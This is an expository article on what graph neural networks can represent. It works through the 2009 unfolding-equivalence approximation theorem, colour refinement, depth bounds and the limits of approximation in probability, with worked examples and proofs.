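# What graph neural networks can and cannot represent: the unfolding-equivalence theorem and its limits

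## What does a graph neural network compute?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a collection of objects (the nodes) and the links between them (the edges). Molecules, social networks and the web all have this form. The network computes a vector of numbers for each node. It works in rounds, and in each round it combines information about the node with the vectors of the nodes linked to it.

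In *Computational capabilities of graph neural networks*, Scarselli, Gori and colleagues (2009) gave an early account of which functions on graphs their own model, the original GNN, can represent. Roughly, it can approximate the functions that give the same output to any two nodes whose surroundings unroll into the same tree. They say this class includes most functions of practical use on graphs.

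### Graphs and the tasks on them

Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them, and ne[n] stands for the set of neighbours of node n. Each node carries a node label l_n, a vector of real numbers that describes the object. Edges can carry labels too, written l_(n,u) for the edge between n and u. In a graph made from a photograph, for instance, each node might stand for a region of even colour, with the region's area, perimeter and average colour as its label. An edge would then join two adjacent regions, and its label might hold the distance between their centres. (Elsewhere in machine learning "label" often means the correct answer to a training example. Here that is the "target".)

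*The Graph Neural Network Model*, the companion paper by Scarselli, Gori and colleagues from the same year, distinguishes two kinds of task. A node-focused task requires one output per node, so the function to learn, τ(G, n), depends on both the graph G and the node n. Examples are sorting web pages by topic and deciding which regions of a photograph belong to a castle. A graph-focused task requires a single output τ(G) for the whole graph, such as the probability that a chemical compound causes a certain disease.

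### From trees to graphs with cycles

Most learning methods of the time required a flat vector as input, so people usually converted a graph into one first and risked losing important links. Recursive neural networks, from which the GNN developed, avoid this step for directed acyclic graphs, such as trees, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node's vector depends only on its own label and its children's vectors, so a program can start at the nodes without children and work upwards, computing each vector once.

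That order is impossible in a graph with a cycle, because if A's vector depends on B's and B's on A's, neither can be computed first. Random-walk models, such as those used to rank web pages, can handle cycles because they pass scores along the links until the scores settle, but their rule is linear and in its basic form has no learnable parameters. Scarselli, Tsoi and colleagues (2004), in *Graphical-Based Learning Environments for Pattern Recognition*, combined the two lines of work and already used the name "graph neural network". Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli (2005) presented the model at a neural-network conference in *A new model for learning in graph domains*. Of the two 2009 journal papers, one covers the model, its training algorithm and the main experiments, and the other covers the approximation theorem, whose proofs were too long to fit in the first.

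### The update equations

The 2009 network attaches to each node n a state x_n, which is the vector it holds for that node while it computes. Two equations define the states and the outputs o_n:

x_n = Σ h(l_n, l_(n,u), x_u, l_u), summed over all neighbours u of n

o_n = g(x_n, l_n)

Here h is the transition function and g is the output function. Both are ordinary neural networks with learned weights, and every node uses the same h and g. Since states appear on both sides of the first equation, it is a system of equations with one unknown vector per node. To solve it, the network starts from arbitrary states and repeatedly computes new states by putting the current ones into the right-hand side. If each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of states by a constant factor, the states converge to a unique fixed point, whatever their starting values.

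Adding up one contribution per neighbour solves two practical problems, according to SAILab, a research group at the University of Siena. A transition function that took all the neighbours at once would need a different number of arguments at different nodes, and where the neighbours have no natural order, it would have to return the same value for every ordering.

Most current models drop the fixed point and apply a set number of layers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the update in two steps. With x_n(k) for the state of node n after layer k, and with x_n(0) = l_n, the steps are:

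a_n(k) = AGGREGATE_k of the vectors x_u(k−1) of all neighbours u of n

x_n(k) = COMBINE_k(x_n(k−1), a_n(k))

AGGREGATE may be a sum, an average or a maximum. COMBINE merges the result with the node's own previous vector. To produce an output for the whole graph, a readout function pools the final vectors of all nodes, for example by adding them. The 2009 network instead takes the output from one designated node. This scheme is called message passing, and according to *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026), it still describes most popular GNNs.

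Apart from the number of rounds, the two designs differ in what they reuse. The 2009 network applies one function h in every round and feeds the labels in afresh each time. A layered network can have different weights in each layer, and the labels enter only at the start, so a node's own information survives only if COMBINE preserves it. Xu and colleagues propose a simple rule of this type:

x_n(k) = MLP_k((1 + ε) x_n(k−1) + Σ x_u(k−1)), summed over the neighbours u of n

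MLP_k is a small feedforward network and ε a number that can be fixed or learned.

### Two rounds by hand

An example graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, and edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, which form a triangle with a tail. The nodes are labeled 4, 0, 8 and 4, the edges have no labels, and each state is a single number.

For the 2009 network, choose h = l_u + x_u/4, so that each neighbour contributes its label plus a quarter of its current state, and start all states at 0. In the first round each node simply receives the sum of its neighbours' labels. A gets 0 + 8 = 8, B gets 4 + 8 = 12, C gets 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and D gets 8. The second round adds a quarter of the neighbours' first-round states to the same sums:

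- A: 8 + (12 + 8)/4 = 13
- B: 12 + (8 + 8)/4 = 16
- C: 8 + (8 + 12 + 8)/4 = 15
- D: 8 + 8/4 = 10

The layered network in this example uses the rule of Xu and colleagues with ε = 1 and an MLP that returns its input unchanged. Each layer therefore doubles a node's number and adds its neighbours' numbers. Node A gets 2 × 4 + 0 + 8 = 16 in the first layer and 2 × 16 + 12 + 24 = 68 in the second.

| Node | Neighbours | Label | 2009 network, round 1 | 2009 network, round 2 | Layered network, layer 1 | Layered network, layer 2 |
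|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 68 |
| B | A, C | 0 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 64 |
| C | A, B, D | 8 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 92 |
| D | C | 4 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 56 |

After one round of the 2009 network, nodes A, C and D all have the value 8, although their positions in the graph differ. The second round gives them different values because it brings in information from two steps away. In that round, D gains 2, a quarter of C's earlier 8. That 8 was the sum of the labels of A, B and D, so half of D's gain is its own label, which C passes back along the edge between them.

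A network with two layers stops after these two rounds, so its output for a node can depend only on nodes at most two steps away. The 2009 network keeps updating the states until they stop changing, which with these numbers is at about 18.9 for A, 22.1 for B, 21.6 for C and 13.4 for D, and then applies g. If g returns 1 for states above 20 and 0 otherwise, the output is 1 at B and C and 0 at A and D, whereas applying g after two rounds would give 0 at every node.

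The example also shows how ε keeps a node's own number distinct from its neighbours' numbers, here by doubling it. With ε = 0, the first layer would give A and B the same number, 4 + 0 + 8 = 12, and they would stay equal in every later layer, because A and its neighbours are the same three nodes as B and its neighbours.

### Why the numbering of nodes cannot matter

A computer has to store the nodes in some order, usually as the rows of a matrix with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. The four nodes above can be ordered in 24 ways, which, with the labels included, give 24 different descriptions of the same graph. The hand calculation did not depend on the order, because each state came from a sum over neighbours, which is the same in any order, and all nodes shared the same functions. Renaming the nodes therefore leaves each node's state unchanged.

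In *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, Sverdlov (2026) states the property with matrices. Let A be the matrix of edges, X the matrix of node labels, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders rows. Renumbering the nodes turns (A, X) into (PAPᵀ, PX). A function F with one output per node should satisfy F(PAPᵀ, PX) = P F(A, X), so that its outputs are reordered in the same way as the nodes. If F instead has one output for the whole graph, it should satisfy F(PAPᵀ, PX) = F(A, X), so that renumbering doesn't change the output.

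Sverdlov stresses that this symmetry is separate from expressive power. It determines which inputs a network must treat alike, but not which of the remaining inputs the network can distinguish. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every node of every graph has this symmetry but cannot distinguish any two nodes.

The order of a node's neighbours sometimes carries meaning, as when the regions around a given region of an image are listed clockwise. For such data, Scarselli and colleagues define a second, positional form of their model, whose transition function takes each neighbour in its assigned position. These positions are part of the graph, and the arbitrary numbering of the nodes still has no effect.

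### Universal approximation for ordinary networks

The 2009 theorem extends a result about feedforward networks, which take a vector of fixed length as input. With one hidden layer, such a network computes a weighted sum Σ β_j ψ(w_j · x + b_j), where x is the input, each term is one hidden unit, and ψ is a "squashing" function that rises from 0 to 1. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that with enough hidden units, these sums can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy everywhere on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For the much wider class of measurable functions, which may be discontinuous, they proved approximation in probability, meaning that for any ε > 0 there is a network whose error exceeds ε only on a set of inputs with total probability below ε. The 2009 theorem also guarantees approximation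 in probability. Hornik (1991) showed that for continuous targets, ψ can be any continuous, bounded and nonconstant function, not only a squashing function.

None of this transfers directly to graphs. A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, but a graph can have any number of nodes. Even for graphs of one size, a feedforward network that read the matrix row by row could give 24 different answers for the 24 descriptions of the four-node graph. A GNN gives the same answer for all 24 by construction, but this constraint may leave it unable to approximate some functions. A universal approximation theorem for GNNs therefore has to specify which functions it covers, whereas the theorem of Hornik and colleagues could cover practically all functions.

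### Representing, learning and generalising

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. The first two are major obstacles, because the theorem does not specify how many units are enough or how to find the weights. On learning, Hornik and colleagues pointed to separate work by White about how fast the number of hidden units may grow with the number of training examples without overfitting.

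A claim that a network "can compute" a function may mean that some choice of weights represents the function, that training finds such weights, or that the trained network gives correct outputs on graphs it was not trained on.

With some choice of weights, a graph neural network computes the number of neighbours of a node exactly on every finite graph. If h equals 1 for every neighbour, then x_n is the number of neighbours, and g only has to return x_n.

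Even when a perfect h exists, training may not find it. The algorithm of Scarselli and colleagues uses gradient descent to reduce the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. It runs the rounds until the states settle, computes how the error would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats.

Suppose it does reach zero error on training graphs in which no node has more than three neighbours. A network with the same h, but with a g that returns min(x_n, 3), also has zero error on those graphs, yet it outputs 3 at a node with ten neighbours. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the algorithm and the starting weights.

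If a theorem proves that no choice of weights lets an architecture closely approximate a function, no amount of training or data will help. A proof that suitable weights exist still leaves open whether training will find them and whether the trained network will work on new graphs.

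## When can the network not tell two nodes apart?

A graph neural network computes a node's state from labels and links alone, so two nodes with the same surroundings end up with the same state, whatever the weights. Scarselli and colleagues defined "the same surroundings" precisely by unrolling the graph into a tree.

### Unrolling a graph into a tree

To build the unfolding tree of a node n, write down its label, draw one branch to each of its neighbours, then a branch from each neighbour to each of that node's own neighbours, and so on. If T_n(d) is the tree cut off at depth d, the recursive definition is:

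T_n(0) = a single node with label l_n

T_n(d) = a root with label l_n, and below it one subtree T_u(d−1) for every neighbour u of n

The subtrees have no order, but repeats count, so a root with two identical subtrees differs from a root with one. If the edges have labels, the branches keep those labels. A branch can go straight back to the node it came from, so n appears again two levels below the root, and the full tree of any node with a neighbour is infinite. Two nodes are unfolding equivalent if their trees agree at every depth.

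As an example, take the triangle with a tail from the hand calculation (edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D), but change B's label from 0 to 4. Now A, B and D have the label 4 and C has the label 8. The trees of depth 2 look like this:

- A: a root 4 with two branches. One leads to a 4 (node B), with a 4 and an 8 below it. The other leads to an 8 (node C), with three 4s below it.
- B: a root 4 with two branches. One leads to a 4 (node A), with a 4 and an 8 below it. The other leads to an 8 (node C), with three 4s below it.
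- D: a root 4 with a single branch to an 8 (node C), with three 4s below it.

A and B have the same tree at every depth because swapping their names leaves the graph unchanged. D has the same label as A, but its tree differs from A's from depth 1 onwards. The node names in brackets are for the reader. The tree contains only labels, so it does not show that two of the four 4s at the bottom of A's tree are A itself.

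### Why equal trees force equal states

For a layered network, the proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, the state of n is its label, which is all that T_n(0) contains. Suppose that after k−1 layers every node's state depends only on its tree of depth k−1. Layer k computes the new state of n from its previous state and the collection of its neighbours' states. The previous state depends only on T_n(k−1), which is T_n(k) without its bottom level. The state of each neighbour u depends only on T_u(k−1), which is one of the subtrees directly below the root of T_n(k). So T_n(k) determines the new state.

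The same induction works for the 2009 network if all states start at 0. Two equivalent nodes then have equal states in every round, so their states converge to the same value. Other starting values lead to the same limit, because the fixed point is unique. The output function g therefore receives the same state and label at both nodes, so it returns the same output.

Two nodes can have the same state even when their trees differ. With B's label back at 0, nodes A and D both had the value 8 after one round of the 2009 network, although A's tree of depth 1 has a 0 and an 8 below the root and D's has only an 8. The transition function in that example added up the neighbours' labels, so the 0 did not change the sum. If every neighbour had contributed its label plus 1, A would have had 10 and D 9.

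A function on nodes preserves unfolding equivalence if it gives equivalent nodes the same output. Scarselli and colleagues showed that these are exactly the functions that depend only on a node's unfolding tree. Every graph neural network of the two designs described so far computes such a function.

### A ring and two triangles

A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles are different graphs, but if all twelve nodes carry the same label, they are all unfolding equivalent. Every node has exactly two neighbours. At depth 0, each node's tree is a single node with the shared label. If all trees of depth d−1 are the same, then each tree of depth d is a root with two copies of that tree below it, so the trees of depth d are also the same. By induction, the trees are the same at every depth.

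No choice of weights can therefore make a network output 1 at nodes that lie on a triangle and 0 at nodes that don't. Pooling the states into one output for the whole graph doesn't help here, because the readout function receives six copies of the same vector for both the ring and the two triangles. A network that classifies graphs as connected or disconnected will therefore get one of them wrong.

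Every node in a single triangle also has this tree. A node's output therefore cannot depend on how many nodes its graph has, although a readout that sums the node states could distinguish three copies of a vector from six. The same argument applies to any two unlabelled regular graphs of the same degree, meaning that every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours.

A tie between interchangeable nodes does not limit the network, because any function that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered must give them the same output. A and B in the relabelled triangle with a tail are interchangeable, and so are the six nodes of the ring. A tie limits what the network can represent only if no renumbering could turn one node into the other, as with a node of the ring and a node of a triangle.

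### Colour refinement finds the same classes

Comparing trees directly soon becomes impractical. In the ring, the bottom level of a tree of depth 20 already has more than a million nodes. Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), needs to store only one colour per node. It starts by giving two nodes the same colour if they have the same label. In each round, every node then receives a new colour:

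c_n(t) = HASH(c_n(t−1), {{c_u(t−1) : u is a neighbour of n}})

The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection in which repeats count. HASH is any rule that assigns different colours to different inputs. The procedure stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes.

On the relabelled triangle with a tail, the first colours separate C from A, B and D. In round 1, A and B each have one neighbour of their own colour and one of C's colour, whereas D's only neighbour is C. This gives the classes {A, B}, {C} and {D}, which round 2 does not split further. On the ring and the two triangles, all nodes start with the same colour and each has two neighbours of that colour, so no round splits them.

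People mostly use the procedure to test whether two graphs are isomorphic, that is, whether renaming the nodes of one graph turns it into the other. If some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic. If every colour occurs equally often in both, the graphs may still not be isomorphic, as with the ring and the triangles.

Two nodes have the same colour after t rounds if and only if their unfolding trees agree to depth t, as D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the approximation capability of GNNs in node classification/regression tasks*. This follows by induction on t. At t = 0, both conditions mean that the labels are equal. For t > 0, suppose the trees agree to depth t. Then they also agree to depth t−1, so by the induction hypothesis the two nodes had the same colour one round earlier. Their subtrees also pair up, so their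 neighbours' colours do too, and HASH receives the same input at both nodes and gives them the same colour. Conversely, if the new colours are equal, the inputs to HASH were equal. The two nodes then have the same label, and their neighbours pair up by colour and hence by tree of depth t−1, so their trees of depth t are equal.

Because of this identity, the later theorems that compare layered networks with colour refinement are also statements about unfolding trees.

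### The same idea in distributed computing

Computer scientists had met these ties almost thirty years before the 2009 network, in networks of anonymous processors. *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) describes the setting. All processors start out identical, those with the same number of connections run the same program, and linked processors exchange messages in each unit of time. A typical task is to elect a leader, so that exactly one processor ends in the state "elected". This is impossible on a ring, because all the processors always share the same state, even though the model allows each one unlimited computing power. Similarly, a larger transition network cannot break a tie between equivalent nodes.

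In 1980 Angluin explained such ties with graph coverings. A connected graph H covers a graph G if some map from H onto G sends edges to edges and matches the neighbours of each node in H one-to-one with the neighbours of its image in G. For example, the six-node ring covers a triangle by wrapping around it twice, so that opposite nodes of the ring land on the same corner. Each node has two neighbours in both graphs, so the processors cannot tell by exchanging messages whether they form a ring of six or a triangle. Angluin observed that the same holds for any graph and its cover, and used colour refinement to decide whether two graphs have a common cover.

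The largest cover of a graph is a tree called the universal cover. Its nodes correspond to the walks that never go straight back along the edge they have just used, while an unfolding tree also includes the walks that do. For both the triangle and the ring, the universal cover is an endless path, with two nodes at each distance from the starting point, whereas each level of the unfolding tree has twice as many nodes as the one before. For two nodes joined by one edge, the universal cover is just that edge, but the unfolding tree is an infinite chain in which the two nodes alternate. Graph neural networks do pass information back along the edge it came from, as C did with D's label in the hand calculation. Yamashita and Kameda, who also worked on anonymous networks, used a tree of all walks, which they called a view.

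Both trees give the same classes. Krebs and Verbitsky prove that universal covers cut off at depth t agree exactly when the colours after t rounds agree. The subtree below a child in a universal cover lacks the branch that leads back to the root, so their proof needs an extra lemma on how to reconstruct a tree from slightly shallower trees rooted at its neighbouring nodes. They note in a footnote that the same result holds for views. For unlabelled graphs, this footnote already contains the node-by-node theorem that D'Inverno and colleagues call completely new. Their contribution is a direct proof that also covers labels.

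### How deep must the trees go?

The definition of equivalence refers to trees of every depth, so checking it directly would take infinitely many comparisons. Scarselli and colleagues gave a depth that is always enough to check, equal to the total number of nodes in the graphs compared.

We can treat the graphs together as one graph with N nodes. A round can split a class of equally coloured nodes but never merge two classes, because each new colour encodes the old one. Once a round splits nothing, any two nodes of the same colour have neighbourhoods with the same colours, so later rounds can't split anything either. Every round before that point adds at least one class. There is at least one class at the start and there can never be more than N, so at most N−1 rounds split anything.

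This count gives a depth of n−1 for two nodes of the same n-node graph, and 2n−1 for nodes of two different graphs with up to n nodes each. Norris proved the n−1 bound for anonymous networks in 1995, improving on the best earlier bound of n², and asked whether a depth of n would be enough for two different graphs.

It is not, as Krebs and Verbitsky showed. For large n they constructed two n-node graphs, with a node in each, whose trees differ but only beyond a depth of about 2n − 16√n. With 10,000 nodes per graph, the depth one has to check is therefore at least about 18,400, and the upper bound is 19,999. (The construction gives depths above n only when n is greater than 256.)

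A simpler example, which they credit to Boldi and Vigna, shows where the factor of two comes from. It uses arrows instead of edges, and each node combines the colours of the nodes whose arrows point to it. The example has two copies of a row of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, with arrows in both directions between neighbours. The first copy has a second arrow from 4 to 5, and the second has an arrow from 5 to itself. In both copies, node 1 receives one arrow and every other node receives two. Round 1 therefore separates node 1 from the rest, round 2 separates node 2, and so on until round 4 separates node 4 from node 5. The two copies of node 5 first differ in round 5, because one receives both its arrows from node 4 and the other receives one from node 4 and one from itself, and nodes 4 and 5 now have different colours. This difference takes four more rounds to reach node 1, so the two copies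 of node 1 first differ in round 9, which is 2 × 5 − 1.

Krebs and Verbitsky get nearly the same result with ordinary edges. Each of their two graphs is a long chain of identical pieces, and the chains differ only in the piece at one end. Colour refinement stops after roughly n rounds on either graph alone, but takes roughly 2n rounds on both together.

For a single graph, the bound of n−1 rounds cannot be improved either. D'Inverno and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kiefer and McKay that n−1 rounds are always enough and that some graphs need all of them.

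### Is the diameter enough?

The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two of its nodes. After that many rounds, information from every node has reached every other node, so one might expect refinement to finish soon afterwards. D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues stated this as a theorem in *A New Perspective on the Approximation Capability of GNNs* (2021), a preprint of their 2024 article. According to its abstract, the test converges within diameter + 1 steps, and a corollary lowers this bound to the diameter.

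D'Inverno and colleagues dropped this claim from the published article, where they give the required depth as 2r−1, in line with Krebs and Verbitsky. Here r is the maximum number of nodes in a graph. The preprint with the earlier bound is still available, but a small example refutes that bound.

Take a path of 12 unlabelled nodes, numbered 1 to 12, and add a hub joined to all of them. Any two nodes on the path are at most two steps apart, by way of the hub, so the diameter is 2. Colour refinement proceeds as follows:

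| Round | Classes of path nodes | Number of classes, with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 12 together, in one class with the hub | 1 |
| 1 | {1, 12}, {2 to 11} | 3 |
| 2 | {1, 12}, {2, 11}, {3 to 10} | 4 |
| 3 | {1, 12}, {2, 11}, {3, 10}, {4 to 9} | 5 |
| 4 | {1, 12}, {2, 11}, {3, 10}, {4, 9}, {5 to 8} | 6 |
| 5 | {1, 12}, {2, 11}, {3, 10}, {4, 9}, {5, 8}, {6, 7} | 7 |

Round 1 sorts the nodes by their number of neighbours: the ends of the path have two each, the other path nodes have three and the hub has twelve. Each later round separates only the next pair of nodes inwards. The hub does not speed this up, because it passes the same information to every path node. Round 6 changes nothing, since nodes 6 and 7 are mirror images. Refinement therefore takes five rounds, whereas the preprint's upper bound is three. For example, nodes 5 and 6 have the same tree down to depth 4 and different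 trees at depth 5.

According to the preprint's proof, a tree deeper than the diameter plus one already includes every node, so adding a level cannot reveal a new difference. But the tree doesn't show which of its entries are the same node. When two trees agree to some depth, corresponding entries may stand for different nodes, whose neighbourhoods can still differ further down.

The gap grows without limit as the path gets longer, so the diameter alone cannot bound the number of rounds. With 100 nodes on the path, refinement takes 49 rounds and the diameter is still 2.

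Krebs and Verbitsky report a bound, proved by Hendrickx, for networks in which every processor numbers its own connections. In such a network with n nodes and diameter d, a depth of order d + d log(n/d) is enough to settle whether two nodes can be told apart. With d fixed at 2, this depth grows only logarithmically in n, whereas the number of rounds on the path with a hub grows in proportion to n. The two differ because a hub that numbers its connections no longer has to treat all path nodes alike.

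### Ties in random graphs

The ring, the long chains and the path with a hub all have a very regular structure, unlike most graphs. Babai, Erdős and Selkow showed in 1980 that for almost all graphs, colour refinement produces a canonical labelling, in which each node gets its own colour. "Almost all" means that the share of n-node graphs where this works approaches 100% as n grows. Krebs and Verbitsky add that two rounds are enough for almost all graphs. Round 1 separates nodes with different numbers of neighbours, and round 2 separates nodes with the same number of neighbours if the neighbour counts of those neighbours differ.

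In a typical random graph, all unfolding trees differ at depth 2, even without labels. "Random" here means that each pair of nodes is joined by an edge with probability 1/2, so every graph on n nodes is equally likely. Real data can look very different. Most atoms in a molecule have one to four bonds, so the number of neighbours alone separates few of them, and many molecules contain rings.

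## What does the 2009 theorem guarantee, and on what conditions?

The 2009 network gives the same output for any two nodes with equal unfolding trees. Scarselli and colleagues proved that, with suitable transition and output functions, it can approximate practically every function that meets this constraint. The approximation is in probability, which weakens the guarantee, and this matters for large graphs.

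### The two halves of the result

Let the domain D be the set of all pairs (G, n) on which the network is supposed to work, where G is a graph and n is one of its nodes. Let F(D) be the set of functions on D that preserve unfolding equivalence.

The negative half, Theorem 4 of the 2009 paper, is that the function φ(G, n) a network computes always belongs to F(D). This follows from the induction over rounds in the previous section. It holds exactly, for all weights and every pair in D.

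Theorems 2 and 3 are the positive half. They start from five things that the user of the theorem may choose freely:

- a target τ, which can be any measurable function in F(D)
- a probability measure P on D, which fixes how likely each graph-node pair is
- an error ε > 0 that the user will tolerate
- a failure probability λ between 0 and 1 that the user will tolerate
- a contraction constant μ between 0 and 1

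For every such choice there is a 2009 network whose function φ satisfies

P(‖τ(G, n) − φ(G, n)‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − λ

where ‖·‖ is any norm, that is, any of the usual ways to measure the length of an output vector. Each round of this network shrinks distances between states by at least the chosen factor μ, and the state of each node is a single real number. One number per node is enough because a real number has unlimited digits, and the proof uses them to encode the node's tree.

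The theorems specify only that the transition and output functions are continuously differentiable. They don't give the number of hidden units a neural network would need to compute these functions. Later papers kept the form of the statement. For example, *Weisfeiler-Lehman goes Dynamic* (2022) has a version for graphs that change over time, with unfolding equivalence redefined for such graphs.

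### Functions of nodes as functions of trees

The functions in F(D) are exactly those that depend only on a node's unfolding tree (Theorem 1). That is, f belongs to F(D) if and only if there is a function κ on trees such that f(G, n) = κ(T_n) for every pair (G, n) in D.

To prove this, first suppose that f(G, n) = κ(T_n). Then two nodes with the same tree get the same value, so f preserves unfolding equivalence. For the other direction, suppose that f preserves it. If a tree T belongs to some node in D, let κ(T) be the value of f at any such node. The choice of node makes no difference, because f has the same value at all of them. If no node in D has the tree T, κ(T) can be anything.

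In the relabelled triangle with a tail, for instance, nodes A and B share a tree, while nodes C and D each have their own. If the domain D contains only this graph, a function in F(D) is determined by three freely chosen values, one per tree, while an unrestricted function on the nodes has four, one per node.

Theorem 1 places no condition on κ, which may be simple, like the number of branches at the root, or may follow no rule.

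### Neighbours with and without positions

Theorem 2 covers the positional form of the network, whose transition function takes each neighbour in an assigned place, and Theorem 3 covers the form that sums one contribution h per neighbour. Each form has its own kind of unfolding tree. On positional graphs the subtrees below a node are ordered, so a node whose first neighbour is labelled 0 and whose second is labelled 8 is not equivalent to a node with the same neighbours in reverse order. On ordinary graphs those two nodes are equivalent.

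More functions therefore qualify on positional graphs, such as "the label of the first neighbour minus the label of the second", which a sum over neighbours cannot compute. However, positions do not always distinguish nodes. Suppose that at every node of the six-node ring and the two triangles, the clockwise neighbour is numbered first and the other second. Every node in both graphs still has the same positional tree, so the ring remains indistinguishable from the triangles.

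Theorem 3 shows that, for graphs without positions, using the sum does not reduce approximation power compared with using a function that takes all the neighbours at once.

### What the probability leaves out

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a user who draws 10,000 graph-node pairs from P should expect at most about 100 of them to have an error above 0.1. The theorem doesn't limit the size of those errors, so it doesn't bound the average error either.

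The theorem also doesn't specify where the failures occur, so they can all fall on graphs above a certain size. This has no counterpart in ordinary feedforward networks, which have a fixed number of inputs. Suppose that under P a pair comes from a graph with k nodes with probability 1/2^k. Graphs with more than ten nodes then have a total probability of 1/1,024, just below 0.001. If the user chooses λ = 0.001, a network that is right on every graph with up to ten nodes and wrong on every larger one satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

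Choosing a different P changes this cut-off but cannot remove it. The probabilities of all graph sizes add up to 1, so for any P, the total probability of sizes above N falls towards 0 as N grows. For every λ, there is therefore a size above which the theorem gives no guarantee.

This is possible because the user fixes P, ε and λ first, and the theorem then guarantees a network, which may be different for each choice. The theorem would be far stronger if one network worked for every P. P could then put all its weight on any single pair, so the error at every pair would have to be at most ε, and the network would be accurate on all graphs of all sizes.

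### One network for each size, or one for all

Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, give this difference a precise form, for targets T(G) with one value per graph. In fixed-size approximation, each number of nodes N may have its own network F_N, which must satisfy

|F_N(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for every graph G with N nodes

In size-uniform approximation, a single network F must satisfy

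|F(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for every graph G in the domain, however large

(Their networks start from random node features, and F stands for the average output.)

On unlabelled graphs, the 2009 theorem guarantees slightly more than the fixed-size version. A single network can be accurate at every node of every graph with up to N nodes, provided the user chooses N in advance. There are only finitely many such graphs, so P can give each of their graph-node pairs a positive probability. If the user sets λ below the smallest of these probabilities, the network cannot fail on any pair.

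One cannot always leave N unspecified, either. Consider the function that is 1 if any node reachable from n has the label 1, and 0 otherwise. It preserves unfolding equivalence, because its value is 1 exactly when a 1 occurs somewhere in the tree. Now compare two long paths of L edges, one with all labels 0 and the other with the label 1 only at the far end. If all states start at 0, the near end has the same state in both paths after L−1 rounds, since the far label has not reached it yet. Because of the contraction, all later rounds together can change that state by at most a constant times μ^(L−1), if distance is measured by the largest difference at any node. As L grows, the two final states approach each other, and so do the outputs, because g is continuous. The correct outputs at the near end remain 0 and 1. So every fixed network errs by almost 1/2 or more on one of the two paths at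 some length, even though the theorem supplies a good network for every P.

Much of the later theory has the same limitation. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes most results on expressive power as non-uniform, meaning they depend on the size of the graph. In the non-uniform setting of *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024), the network may grow with the size of the input graph.

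For unlabelled graphs, the positive half of the theorem means that a 2009 network can store any finite table that assigns a value to each tree, so κ need not follow a rule. The target could even be a function that no computer program can compute, because the network only has to match a finite part of it.

### Why measurable targets matter

Roughly speaking, a function is measurable if events such as its value being above 3 always have a defined probability. Practically every function that anyone can write down is measurable. Continuity is a much stronger condition, because it requires small changes in the labels to cause only small changes in the function's value.

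Many classification tasks have discontinuous targets. Suppose the target is 1 at nodes with a label of at least 0.5 and 0 at all others. To stay within 0.4 of this target everywhere, the network's output would have to be at most 0.4 for labels just below 0.5 and at least 0.6 at 0.5 itself. This is impossible because the output is continuous in the label. A guarantee for this target therefore cannot cover every input.

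This target is easy to approximate in probability. Let the output be 0 up to 0.5 − δ, then rise in a straight line to 1 at 0.5 and stay there. It is wrong only for labels strictly between 0.5 − δ and 0.5. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability δ. For any other distribution, the probability also shrinks to 0 with δ, although δ may have to be much smaller if many labels lie just below the threshold. The network is chosen after P, so δ can depend on P.

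Most of the later universality theorems instead cover only continuous functions, but guarantee a small error on all inputs from a compact set (for labels, a closed and bounded set of values). *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls a class of networks universal if it can approximate every continuous function that respects the symmetry in this way. Such theorems usually rest on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about when a family of functions can approximate all continuous ones. D'Inverno and colleagues object that target functions in applications may well have steps, and that a proof by Stone–Weierstrass does not indicate how many layers or features the network needs.

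The 2009 theorem covers the steps and also allows labels of any size, because very large labels can go into the discarded set along with very large graphs. But it guarantees nothing about any individual input, and with a threshold the failures occur near the borderline, where accuracy may matter most to the user. On unlabelled graphs the distinction disappears, because there are no labels to vary.

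### When every function qualifies

Labels can give different trees to nodes that would otherwise have the same one. D'Inverno and colleagues illustrate this with a regular graph. If one node has a different label from the rest, nodes at different distances from it have different trees. In the six-node ring, this gives four classes: the differently labelled node, its two neighbours, the next two nodes and the one opposite. If all labels differ, every node has its own tree.

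If all nodes have distinct labels, every function on D preserves unfolding equivalence (Corollary 1 of the 2009 paper). This condition only restricts a function's values on equivalent nodes, and no two nodes are equivalent here because their unfolding trees differ at the root. Theorems 2 and 3 then imply that the network can approximate any measurable function.

The labels must be distinct across the whole domain, so no label may occur twice, even in two different graphs, because the argument compares nodes across the whole domain. People tend to number the nodes within each graph, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose one graph is a triangle whose nodes have the labels 1, 2 and 3, and a second graph consists of the same triangle and a separate triangle with the labels 4, 5 and 6. All labels differ within each graph, but node 1 has the same tree in both, because no walk from it reaches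 the second triangle. The network must give node 1 the same output in both graphs, so that output cannot indicate how many nodes the graph has or whether the graph is connected.

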